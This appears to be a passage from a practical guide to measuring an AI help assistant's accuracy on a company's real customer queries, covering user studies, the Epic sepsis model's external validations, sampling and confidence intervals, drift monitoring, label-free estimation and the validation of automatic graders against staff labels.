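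### A model tested without its users

Predefined metrics normally score the model's reply to a complete question. Real customers leave things out, ask follow-up questions, and sometimes misunderstand or disbelieve the answer. The supplier cares whether the customer ends up knowing the right thing to do.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much difference the user makes. The study used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models. In the main study, 650 people recruited online answered a few questions alone and then others with a chatbot, which they could consult however they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They also asked each model every question directly, 50 times.

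When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many standard tests require, their accuracy differed from their users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, the gap shrank to 10 points, so about half of it came from an artificial test format that a vendor could change.

The rest of the gap depended on the subject and the model. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues found that users lowered accuracy by making the questions more ambiguous than the originals. Users also raised it by catching some of the model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to catch.

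The comparison between the models may be the most useful result for a buyer. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when each worked alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first attempted the question themselves. A company that paid extra for GPT-4o because of the 25-point lead would have gained much less than it expected. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details, so the exact gaps probably won't hold today. The participants also had no personal stake in the questions beyond the ten cents, unlike somebody who can't pay a bill.

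The software around a model can also affect its accuracy. Evaluators usually test a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, while most of the public uses it through a chat product with hidden instructions and settings. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API. Repeated attempts at the same question were also slightly more consistent through the API.

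Wang and colleagues turned off memory, and web search where they could, and sent the prompts in each pair within seconds of each other. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions or adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap between the API and the chat product. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, since providers don't reveal exactly which version the chat product uses.

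A user's past conversations can also change a model's answers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) tested models through simulated accounts with a history or a personal profile. MMLU scores varied between accounts by about as much as the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard (3.7 points).

The energy supplier's assistant will have its own instructions and documents, and perhaps access to customers' accounts. Some of these additions should help, as the right document did in the fmeval experiments. The vendor's score is for the bare model, so it can't show whether the whole system performs better or worse.

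### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had this problem with a much simpler kind of model. Epic Systems sells electronic health records and supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. The first version recalculated the risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the risk passed a threshold. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

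Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019, which covered about 38,500 stays by more than 27,000 adults. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

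Much of the argument that followed was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. But clinicians miss some cases, and a model that flags sepsis only after they have recognised it adds little. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded risk scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

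Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a definition he considered less useful to hospitals and patients. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's range therefore has at least two possible causes, different patients and different definitions of the outcome, and the Michigan figures alone don't separate their effects.

A later study shows how much the definition of sepsis alone can change a model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently in a Massachusetts hospital group and scored its predictions for 198,494 encounters against three established definitions. The same predictions for the same patients had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition.

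Epic objected to the Michigan study on other grounds, telling Jercich that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. The objection is fair for false alarms, because a higher threshold would reduce their share. But a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

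The researchers and Epic also interpreted one result differently. Of 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged 183 in which the patient did not receive antibiotics in time. The researchers considered this a small benefit for so many alerts, while Epic saw 183 people whom the hospital might otherwise have missed. An accuracy figure can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on how much staff time a hospital is willing to spend on each additional case.

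Results from elsewhere suggest that Michigan was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider spread of outside results, from 0.47 to 0.83.

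Differences in patient mix probably explain some of that spread. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

Not all of Epic's figures were too high. For its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, Epic's own results averaged 0.80, close to Patel and colleagues' pooled estimate of 0.79. For a model that predicts death within a longer period, Epic's figure was 0.89 and the pooled estimate was 0.76. A hospital that looked only at Epic's documents could not have told which of Epic's figures to trust.

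Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 227,000 encounters at four US health systems that had all retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were about right overall but understated the variation between hospitals.

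Each hospital still has a lot to check, even with the improved model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so copying the threshold from one to the other would have worked badly. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

Epic advises against relying on the model during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window, so an AUC of 0.92 doesn't measure how well the model performs on them. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

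Dutta and colleagues also found a weak slice. Under the definition that gave an overall AUC of 0.89, the AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was raised by the 135,163 visits that ended without admission, few of which involved sepsis. A model can fairly easily give a very sick inpatient a higher risk score than someone who goes home the same day, and the overall AUC includes many such comparisons. Because AUC depends on comparisons between slices as well as within them, the reweighting formula for accuracy doesn't work for it, and a hospital can't calculate the overall AUC from a list of slice results.

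### When rankings survive

A test score can be a poor estimate of how well a model will perform and still show which model is better. The strongest evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers have long compared models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 another team built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by following the original procedure as closely as it could. Small differences between the two sets changed the models' accuracy substantially, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

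In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and scored each on data from its training distribution and on data from a different one. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the pairs of scores fell almost exactly on a line, with an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. Some other comparisons used WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The *R*² was 0.984 when the shift was to satellite images from later years. When it was to wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the *R*² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet.

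The line appears after a change of scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P).$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. As long as *β* is positive, a model with a higher *A<sub>P</sub>* will tend to have a higher *A<sub>Q</sub>*. To estimate *A<sub>Q</sub>* from *A<sub>P</sub>*, a customer also needs *α* and *β*, which vary from one pair of datasets to the next. The only way to estimate them is to score several models on both datasets. A customer could therefore use vendors' scores to choose a good model and still not know how often it will be wrong.

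Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, is one of the clearest exceptions to this pattern. The task is to spot tumours in images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that got 95% on images from hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the first score could not be used to tell which models would fail.

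Other exceptions arise when models learn a clue that works only in the original data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour hinted at the right answer, and deliberately mislabelled some of the examples. The new test data had correct labels, and colour was a weaker hint. Models that did better on the original data also did better on the new data when few training examples were mislabelled, but did worse when many were. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading clues of this kind can also bend the line relating the two scores into a crescent.

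The crescent matters for customers who might run two models on live queries and treat agreement as a sign that both are right. Agreement can help predict accuracy on new data when the usual line holds. But when both models rely on the same misleading clue, they make the same mistakes, and *Accuracy on the Curve* found that agreement then overstates accuracy.

These experiments mostly concern classifiers trained on a known dataset, whereas a commercial language model is trained on a vast and largely undisclosed body of text. Recent comparisons of language models give some support to the same pattern. *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as office assistants, ranked them much as two demanding exams did, with correlations above 0.9, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was only 0.74. Of these results, only the Arena comparison involves users'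 judgement, and it doesn't measure how often the replies were correct.

*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, comes closer to the supplier's problem because it includes government data that isn't public. On question answering, the ranking from public data alone had a correlation of 0.877 with the ranking from all the data, but about 41% of the models moved by five or more places, with the most movement among the better models. The disagreement between public and non-public data is probably larger than this, because the full ranking includes the public data. Both rankings also use prepared questions rather than a log of what people actually asked.

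The link between benchmark scores and user preference looks weaker for voice assistants. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) found that existing speech benchmarks had limited power to predict which models people preferred in conversation.

The energy supplier could reasonably use the vendor's scores to rule out models that are far behind the rest. The scores are less useful for choosing between the leaders, because small differences in strength on particular topics can decide their order. In the constructed example, the new version scored 91.15% on the vendor's test but did more than four points worse than the old version on the live mix.

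## Measuring accuracy on the deployment's own queries, before and after launch

The energy supplier can find out how often the assistant will be wrong by collecting some of its own customers' queries, working out the right answers and counting the assistant's mistakes. A few hundred queries are often enough if the supplier chooses them carefully.

### Choosing the queries

The supplier first has to define the population, meaning all the queries that the result should describe. "Everything customers type into the website's help box between October and March" is a usable definition, while "customer questions" leaves unclear whether emails and phone calls count. The dates matter because a trial in July would include few people worried about heating bills.

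If the supplier already has a log from a search box or live chat, it can draw queries at random from that log. A pilot with a small share of visitors is slower but shows how people write to this assistant. Staff shouldn't pick the queries by hand, because they are likely to favour clear ones.

Dividing the log into slices and sampling each in proportion to its share of the traffic also helps. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends always sampling this way when testing computer vision models, and the arithmetic is the same for text. In the constructed example, a proportional sample of 400 has 160 queries about billing, 140 about tariffs and 100 about payment hardship.

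Neyman allocation goes further by taking more queries from slices where right and wrong answers are more evenly mixed. Based on the vendor's accuracies, it would divide the 400 queries into about 104, 150 and 146. The margin of error on overall accuracy would be 3.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the proportional sample and 3.7 for a sample that ignored topics. The gain is small and depends on a good guess at each slice's accuracy. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studied a related design, in which people review a sample of a grader model's verdicts, and found that unequal sampling reduced the number of reviews by up to 12.9% in a favourable case.

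A better reason to sample unequally is that wrong answers to some rare queries can do serious harm. Suppose, still in the constructed example, that 2% of queries come from households that depend on powered medical equipment. A random sample of 400 would include about eight of them. If the assistant got five of those right, its accuracy for these households could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 86%. The supplier therefore draws another 52 of their queries from the log and finds that the assistant got 36 of the 60 right.

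The supplier can't simply add the extra queries to the total. If the assistant got 311 of the other 392 queries right, pooling everything gives 347 out of 452, or 76.8%. That is too low, because the medical households now make up 13% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic corrects this:

$$0.98 \times \frac{311}{392} + 0.02 \times \frac{36}{60} = 78.95\%.$$

### Writing the reference answers

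Someone who knows the supplier's tariffs and rules should write the right answer to each query before seeing the assistant's reply, because a fluent reply can seem right when it is wrong or make an omission harder to notice. They should also record each answer's date and source document, so that colleagues can find which answers to update when a price changes.

Two people should write answers independently for at least part of the sample. If they disagree, the query may be ambiguous, or the supplier's rules may be unclear.

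Some queries have no answer in the supplier's documents. These should stay in the sample, because dropping them would make the test easier than the system's actual work. Their reference answers can be responses such as "ask for the account number" or "pass to a member of staff".

### The margin of error

In the constructed example, the assistant answers 316 of the 400 randomly chosen queries correctly, which is 79%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its accuracy on the whole population. With *p̂* for the observed accuracy, *n* for the number of queries and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

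$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Topic | Queries | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 160 | 148 | 92.5% | 87.3% to 95.7% |
| Tariffs | 140 | 108 | 77.1% | 69.5% to 83.3% |
| Payment hardship | 100 | 60 | 60.0% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| All | 400 | 316 | 79.0% | 74.7% to 82.7% |

The vendor's 90.75% is far outside the overall interval, so an unlucky choice of queries is unlikely to explain the gap. The supplier's estimate of 82.75%, from reweighting the vendor's slices, is just outside the interval, but it has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the two results don't really conflict. Accuracy on payment hardship is known only to within about 10 points.

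The simpler textbook formula is *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It gives almost the same interval for 400 queries but works badly for small samples. If the assistant got all 30 queries in a slice right, the simple formula would give an accuracy of 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval would run from 88.6% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 items and a score of 0.88, where the simple interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955.

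Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracy. The simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chose Wilson for right-or-wrong data, after comparing several methods on simulated and real evaluations.

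All these formulas assume the queries are independent. Ten messages from one customer carry less information than ten messages from different people, so an interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow. Sampling one query per customer is the easiest way to avoid this.

### How many queries to label

The number of queries depends on the decision. Suppose the supplier has decided to launch only if the whole interval lies above 75%. The 400 queries have ruled out the vendor's figure, but the interval starts at 74.7%, so the assistant narrowly fails. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the required accuracy and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy the supplier expects, the number of queries that gives a four-in-five chance of a clear result is roughly

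$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

If the requirement is 75% and the assistant's true accuracy is 79%, the supplier needs to label about 890 queries to show that the assistant meets the requirement. If the requirement were 90%, about 70 queries would be enough to show that it falls short. The supplier should set the number of queries in advance. If it labels 50 at a time and stops as soon as the whole confidence interval is above 75%, it will approve too many assistants that don't meet the requirement.

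Labelling another 490 queries may not be the best use of the supplier's staff, though. The interval for payment hardship lies entirely below 75%, so the supplier already knows that the assistant isn't ready for that topic. If it sends those queries to staff instead, the assistant's accuracy on the rest is 256 out of 300, or 85.3%, with an interval from 80.9% to 88.9%. The supplier could then launch for billing and tariffs, as long as a separate test shows that its software can recognise hardship queries.

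### Before there are any logs

A company without a log of user queries can ask future users what they would want to know. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology by asking students what they had recently needed to know about their studies. They got 322 different questions from 89 people and compared them with 1,851 synthetic questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's web pages and documents.

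| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Most common topic | Syllabi and electives (19.1%) | Class schedule (27.0%) |
| Not answerable from a single page or document | 0% | 49% |
| Right source in the top five search results | 82% to 90% | 53% to 55% |

A typical synthetic question asked what administrative conditions a student had to meet to register for the next semester, whereas one student wrote "Timetable?" The last row of the table compares three versions of the chatbot's search on only the 165 student questions that had a suitable source. Even 55% overstates how well the search worked, because a program that returned the same five popular pages for every question would have done equally well.

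The synthetic questions also favoured the slowest version, which took eight times as long as the fastest. On the students' questions, it found the right source 52.7% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best version. The difference was three questions, too few to show that the slowest version is worse, but there was no sign that the extra time improved accuracy.

Survey answers are also an imperfect substitute for a log. Kucia and Gawlik note that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, and that several questions from the same student aren't independent. They also tried only one way of generating questions.

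Synthetic queries can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) studied a search system already in use. More than 90% of the synthetic queries needed extra help from a language model to find the right article. Only 27.8% of real queries did, because users typed short phrases that matched the articles' own words. Since synthetic queries can mislead in either direction, no fixed adjustment would turn a synthetic score into a realistic one.

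Synthetic queries are more useful for covering cases that a small sample would miss. *CoEval* (2026) describes a generator that produces a minimum number of items for every combination of chosen attributes, such as topic, difficulty and length. The energy supplier could use one to create 50 test questions about medical equipment before any household with such equipment had written in. But the supplier can't use the generated questions to estimate what share of customers will ask about medical equipment, or to predict how they will word their questions.

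Kucia and Gawlik recommend using both kinds, with 50 to 100 questions from real users. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 points when accuracy is near 79%, which is small enough to reveal a large problem.

### Sampling again after launch

On Microsoft's blog for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, skohlmeier (2026), in *Generally Available*, lists several reasons why quality changes after launch. Providers update their models, developers edit prompts, search indexes go out of date, and users ask things that no one thought to test. A company should therefore label a fresh random sample at regular intervals, and an extra one when:

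- the vendor updates the model, or the company changes the assistant's instructions or documents
- a price, a company policy or the law changes
- a new group of users arrives, for example because the company has bought a competitor

After a model update, the company can run the old and new versions on the same labelled queries, as long as the reference answers are still correct. After a policy change, it has to rewrite the affected answers, and for a new group of users it needs new queries.

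An extra sample should concentrate on whatever has changed. In the constructed example, the supplier's new tariffs reduced accuracy on the live mix from 82.75% to 77.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the deployer would need about 900 labelled queries from before the change and 900 from after it. Accuracy on tariff queries alone fell from 85% to 70%, and about 120 of those queries from each period would give the same chance of detecting the drop.

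### The population stability index

Labelling takes time, so companies often watch cheaper signals between samples. One of the best known is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring and measures how far the shares of different categories have moved. If *w<sub>k</sub>* is category *k*'s share in the reference data and *q<sub>k</sub>* is its share now, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (q_k - w_k)\,\ln\frac{q_k}{w_k}.$$

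For the constructed example, the reference is the vendor's test set:

| Topic | Vendor's share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 70% | 40% | 0.168 |
| Tariffs | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Payment hardship | 5% | 25% | 0.322 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.52 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The example's PSI of 0.52 is well above the 0.25 threshold, and the change in mix lowered the assistant's accuracy by eight points.

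But the index doesn't measure accuracy. If the live mix moved back to the vendor's shares, the PSI would again be 0.52, and accuracy would rise by eight points. When the supplier changed its tariffs, accuracy fell by more than five points, but the PSI was 0 because customers kept asking about the same topics in the same proportions.

The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains a correction that Yurdakul and Naranjo published in 2021. With *n* items in the reference sample, *m* in the new sample and *r* categories, the quantity

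$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has really changed. With three topics, 1,000 test items and 400 live queries, any PSI above 0.021 is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level. With only 50 queries in each sample, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about 29% of the time. Ba warns against treating the reference shares as exact when they also come from a sample. With five categories and equal samples, this mistake raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 31%.

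*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a rare category can also dominate the total and set off a false alarm. If customers start asking about a topic that the vendor never tested, such as moving house, the formula divides by zero. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite when a category is empty.

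An alarm level is hard to choose in advance for any measure of this kind. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that the reference data can't help, because they contain no examples of the change that the alarm should catch. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers rely on such measures even though they correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Engineers often have little choice, because the outcomes they need may arrive months later, as when a bank waits to see whether borrowers repay.

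### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled queries. Each needs an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current inputs. Reweighting by slice is a simple version, and both assume that only the inputs have changed. Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They measured the model's performance with F1, this time counting precision and recall over customers instead of words.

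When less active customers became more common, importance weighting estimated the F1 score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming that nothing had changed. In a second test, a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers. Many of them were still active and unlikely to leave, so zero activity no longer had the same relation to leaving as in the labelled data. The error of importance weighting rose to 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

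Other methods use the model's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and averaging the highest probability for each example gives an estimate of accuracy, though it tends to be too high. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold. If the model gets 79% of the labelled examples right, the method sets the threshold so that 79% of them score above it. If only 70% of next month's unlabelled examples score above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy for that month is 70%.

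This method assumes that a given level of confidence continues to correspond to roughly the same chance of being right. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of image and text classification tasks. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They report 43% less estimation error on real-world classification tasks. They tested on images, mostly with changes in how the images were captured, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approach would work for a help assistant.

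The assumption often doesn't hold exactly. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that confidence-based estimates get worse under natural distribution shifts. Training a separate model to predict which answers will be right doesn't solve the problem either. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that such predictors learn which kinds of question were easy in their training data, and that what they learn doesn't carry over to other data.

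A help assistant writes sentences instead of choosing a label, so its answer has no single probability to use. One alternative is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answer stays the same. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from a graduate-level science test and a mathematics competition. Consistency weakly predicted correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

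GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The questions are difficult and the model is from 2025, so this error rate shouldn't be applied to a current assistant answering questions about bills. But Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7.

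### Agreement between models

A company can also ask several models the same questions and measure how often they agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) used agreement to estimate accuracy. It showed that when agreement between pairs of neural networks on new data is plotted against their agreement on the original data, the points often fall on nearly the same line that Miller and colleagues had found for accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a company can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert a model's accuracy on the original data into an estimate for the new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapted the method to large pretrained models.

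The method assumes that the accuracy line exists and matches the agreement line. The original paper doesn't claim that this is always true, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) states that neither pattern holds under every kind of shift.

Recent tests of simple agreement between language models give mixed results. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Where the models agreed more, they were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.94. A researcher could use agreement to tell easy settings from hard ones, but even with a correlation this high, 90% agreement doesn't imply 90% accuracy.

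*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the agreed human labels. Judging the labels only by agreement between the models would therefore have greatly overstated their accuracy.

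Agreement between models is limited evidence that an answer is correct, partly because different models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more errors in common, so buying better models won't necessarily make their agreement more informative.

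### Why concept shift needs labels

In the constructed example, none of these methods would detect the tariff change. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the assistant gives the same replies with the same confidence. Any calculation that uses only the queries and the replies therefore returns the same estimate before and after the change, although accuracy on tariff queries has fallen by 15 points. A second model wouldn't help if it had also learned the old prices.

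Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the labelled data and the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions about the shift that are strong enough to determine the correct labels. No such assumptions are available for arbitrary concept shift.

Sometimes the text of a query doesn't contain the fact that decides the right answer. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies shifts in variables that a model can't observe in its input. Two of the supplier's customers might ask, "Will my price go up in April?" and need different answers because one has a fixed-price contract. If more customers switch to fixed-price contracts, the right answers change even though the queries in the log look the same.

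Label-free estimates are still useful for deciding which queries to label. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines such an estimate with labels for selected examples. A sudden fall in confidence on tariff queries would be a good reason to label 100 of them, but the next regular sample is needed even if confidence is steady.

### What vendors' monitors track

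Microsoft's Foundry automates much of this work. It records response times, error rates and the amount of text processed, and runs its evaluators on a sample of live traffic. It can also repeat tests on a fixed dataset and send an alert when a score falls below a chosen level.

A fixed dataset is good for detecting changes in the assistant because the questions stay the same. For the same reason, it can't detect changes in what customers ask. It will also miss changes in the right answers unless someone updates its reference answers.

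The built-in evaluators for live traffic include coherence, relevance and groundedness, which is whether the documents given to the model support its reply. In the constructed example, if the assistant accurately quoted last year's price list, its reply would be coherent, relevant and grounded, but the price would be wrong. Testing and production use the same evaluators, and the blog post claims that their scores therefore mean the same thing. But a grader model that works well on test questions may work less well on the messages customers send.

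Google Cloud's evaluation service can draw a dataset from production logs, and it needs reference answers for only some metrics. The supplier could use the service to collect its regular sample, then have its staff write the reference answers from the current price list.

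## Checking an automatic grader against human judgement

The energy supplier's staff can label a few hundred replies by hand, but a grader model can score thousands overnight, which is one reason so many vendors' metrics now use one. A grader also makes mistakes, and its error rate can change with the queries, the model whose answers it grades, and the wording of its instructions. The supplier therefore has to test the grader as well as the assistant.

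The case for graders is strongest for open-ended answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that metrics based on similarity to a reference answer don't work well for questions without a single right answer. A competent grader should pass the correct reply "No, switching is free", which word-level F1 scored 0. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the aim as judging meaning more flexibly than automatic metrics can, without the work of human annotation.

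### Labelling a sample blind

The supplier already has 400 randomly chosen queries, with reference answers that staff wrote in advance. To check the grader, two members of staff separately decide whether each of the assistant's replies is right. They don't see the grader's verdicts, which could influence them. If the supplier is comparing two assistants, it should also hide which one wrote each reply.

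Staff should first compare their labels with each other's, because a grader can't be expected to agree with people much more often than people agree among themselves. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes a study of the company's own evaluators that used 600 synthetic conversations, five grader models and seven human experts. The experts agreed with one another on 89% to 93% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but on only 60% to 70% of scores out of five.

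The rate at which people agree with each other can change how a grader's result looks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. This looks better beside the 66% that Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, cites for agreement between people on Chatbot Arena.

In the constructed example, the two staff members agree on 92 of the first 100 replies. Several disagreements are about correct replies that leave out a condition, so the staff write a rule for those cases, label the remaining replies, and settle the other disagreements together. They then look at the grader's verdicts.

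| Staff's label | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 16 | 316 | 95% |
| Wrong | 25 | 59 | 84 | 30% |

The two pass rates are the most useful result of this exercise. The rate for wrong answers is much less certain because the sample contains only 84 wrong answers. Its 95% interval runs from 21% to 40%. The supplier should also calculate both rates for each topic.

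| Topic | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy according to grader | Accuracy according to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 143 of 148 (97%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Tariffs | 103 of 108 (95%) | 5 of 32 (16%) | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Payment hardship | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 72.0% | 60.0% |

The grader's accuracy figure for tariffs is correct only because the five wrong answers it passed cancel out the five right ones it failed. For payment hardship, it overstates accuracy by 12 points. The overall share of wrong answers it passes also depends on the mix of topics. With the vendor's mix, which has few hardship queries, that share would have been about 21% instead of 30%. A vendor could therefore validate a grader honestly on its own questions and still report an error rate that is too low for the supplier's queries.

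### Why raw agreement misleads

The grader and the staff agree on 359 of the 400 replies, or 89.75%. But a grader that passed every reply would have agreed with staff on 79%, because staff marked that share right. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, that grader would agree with staff 95% of the time.

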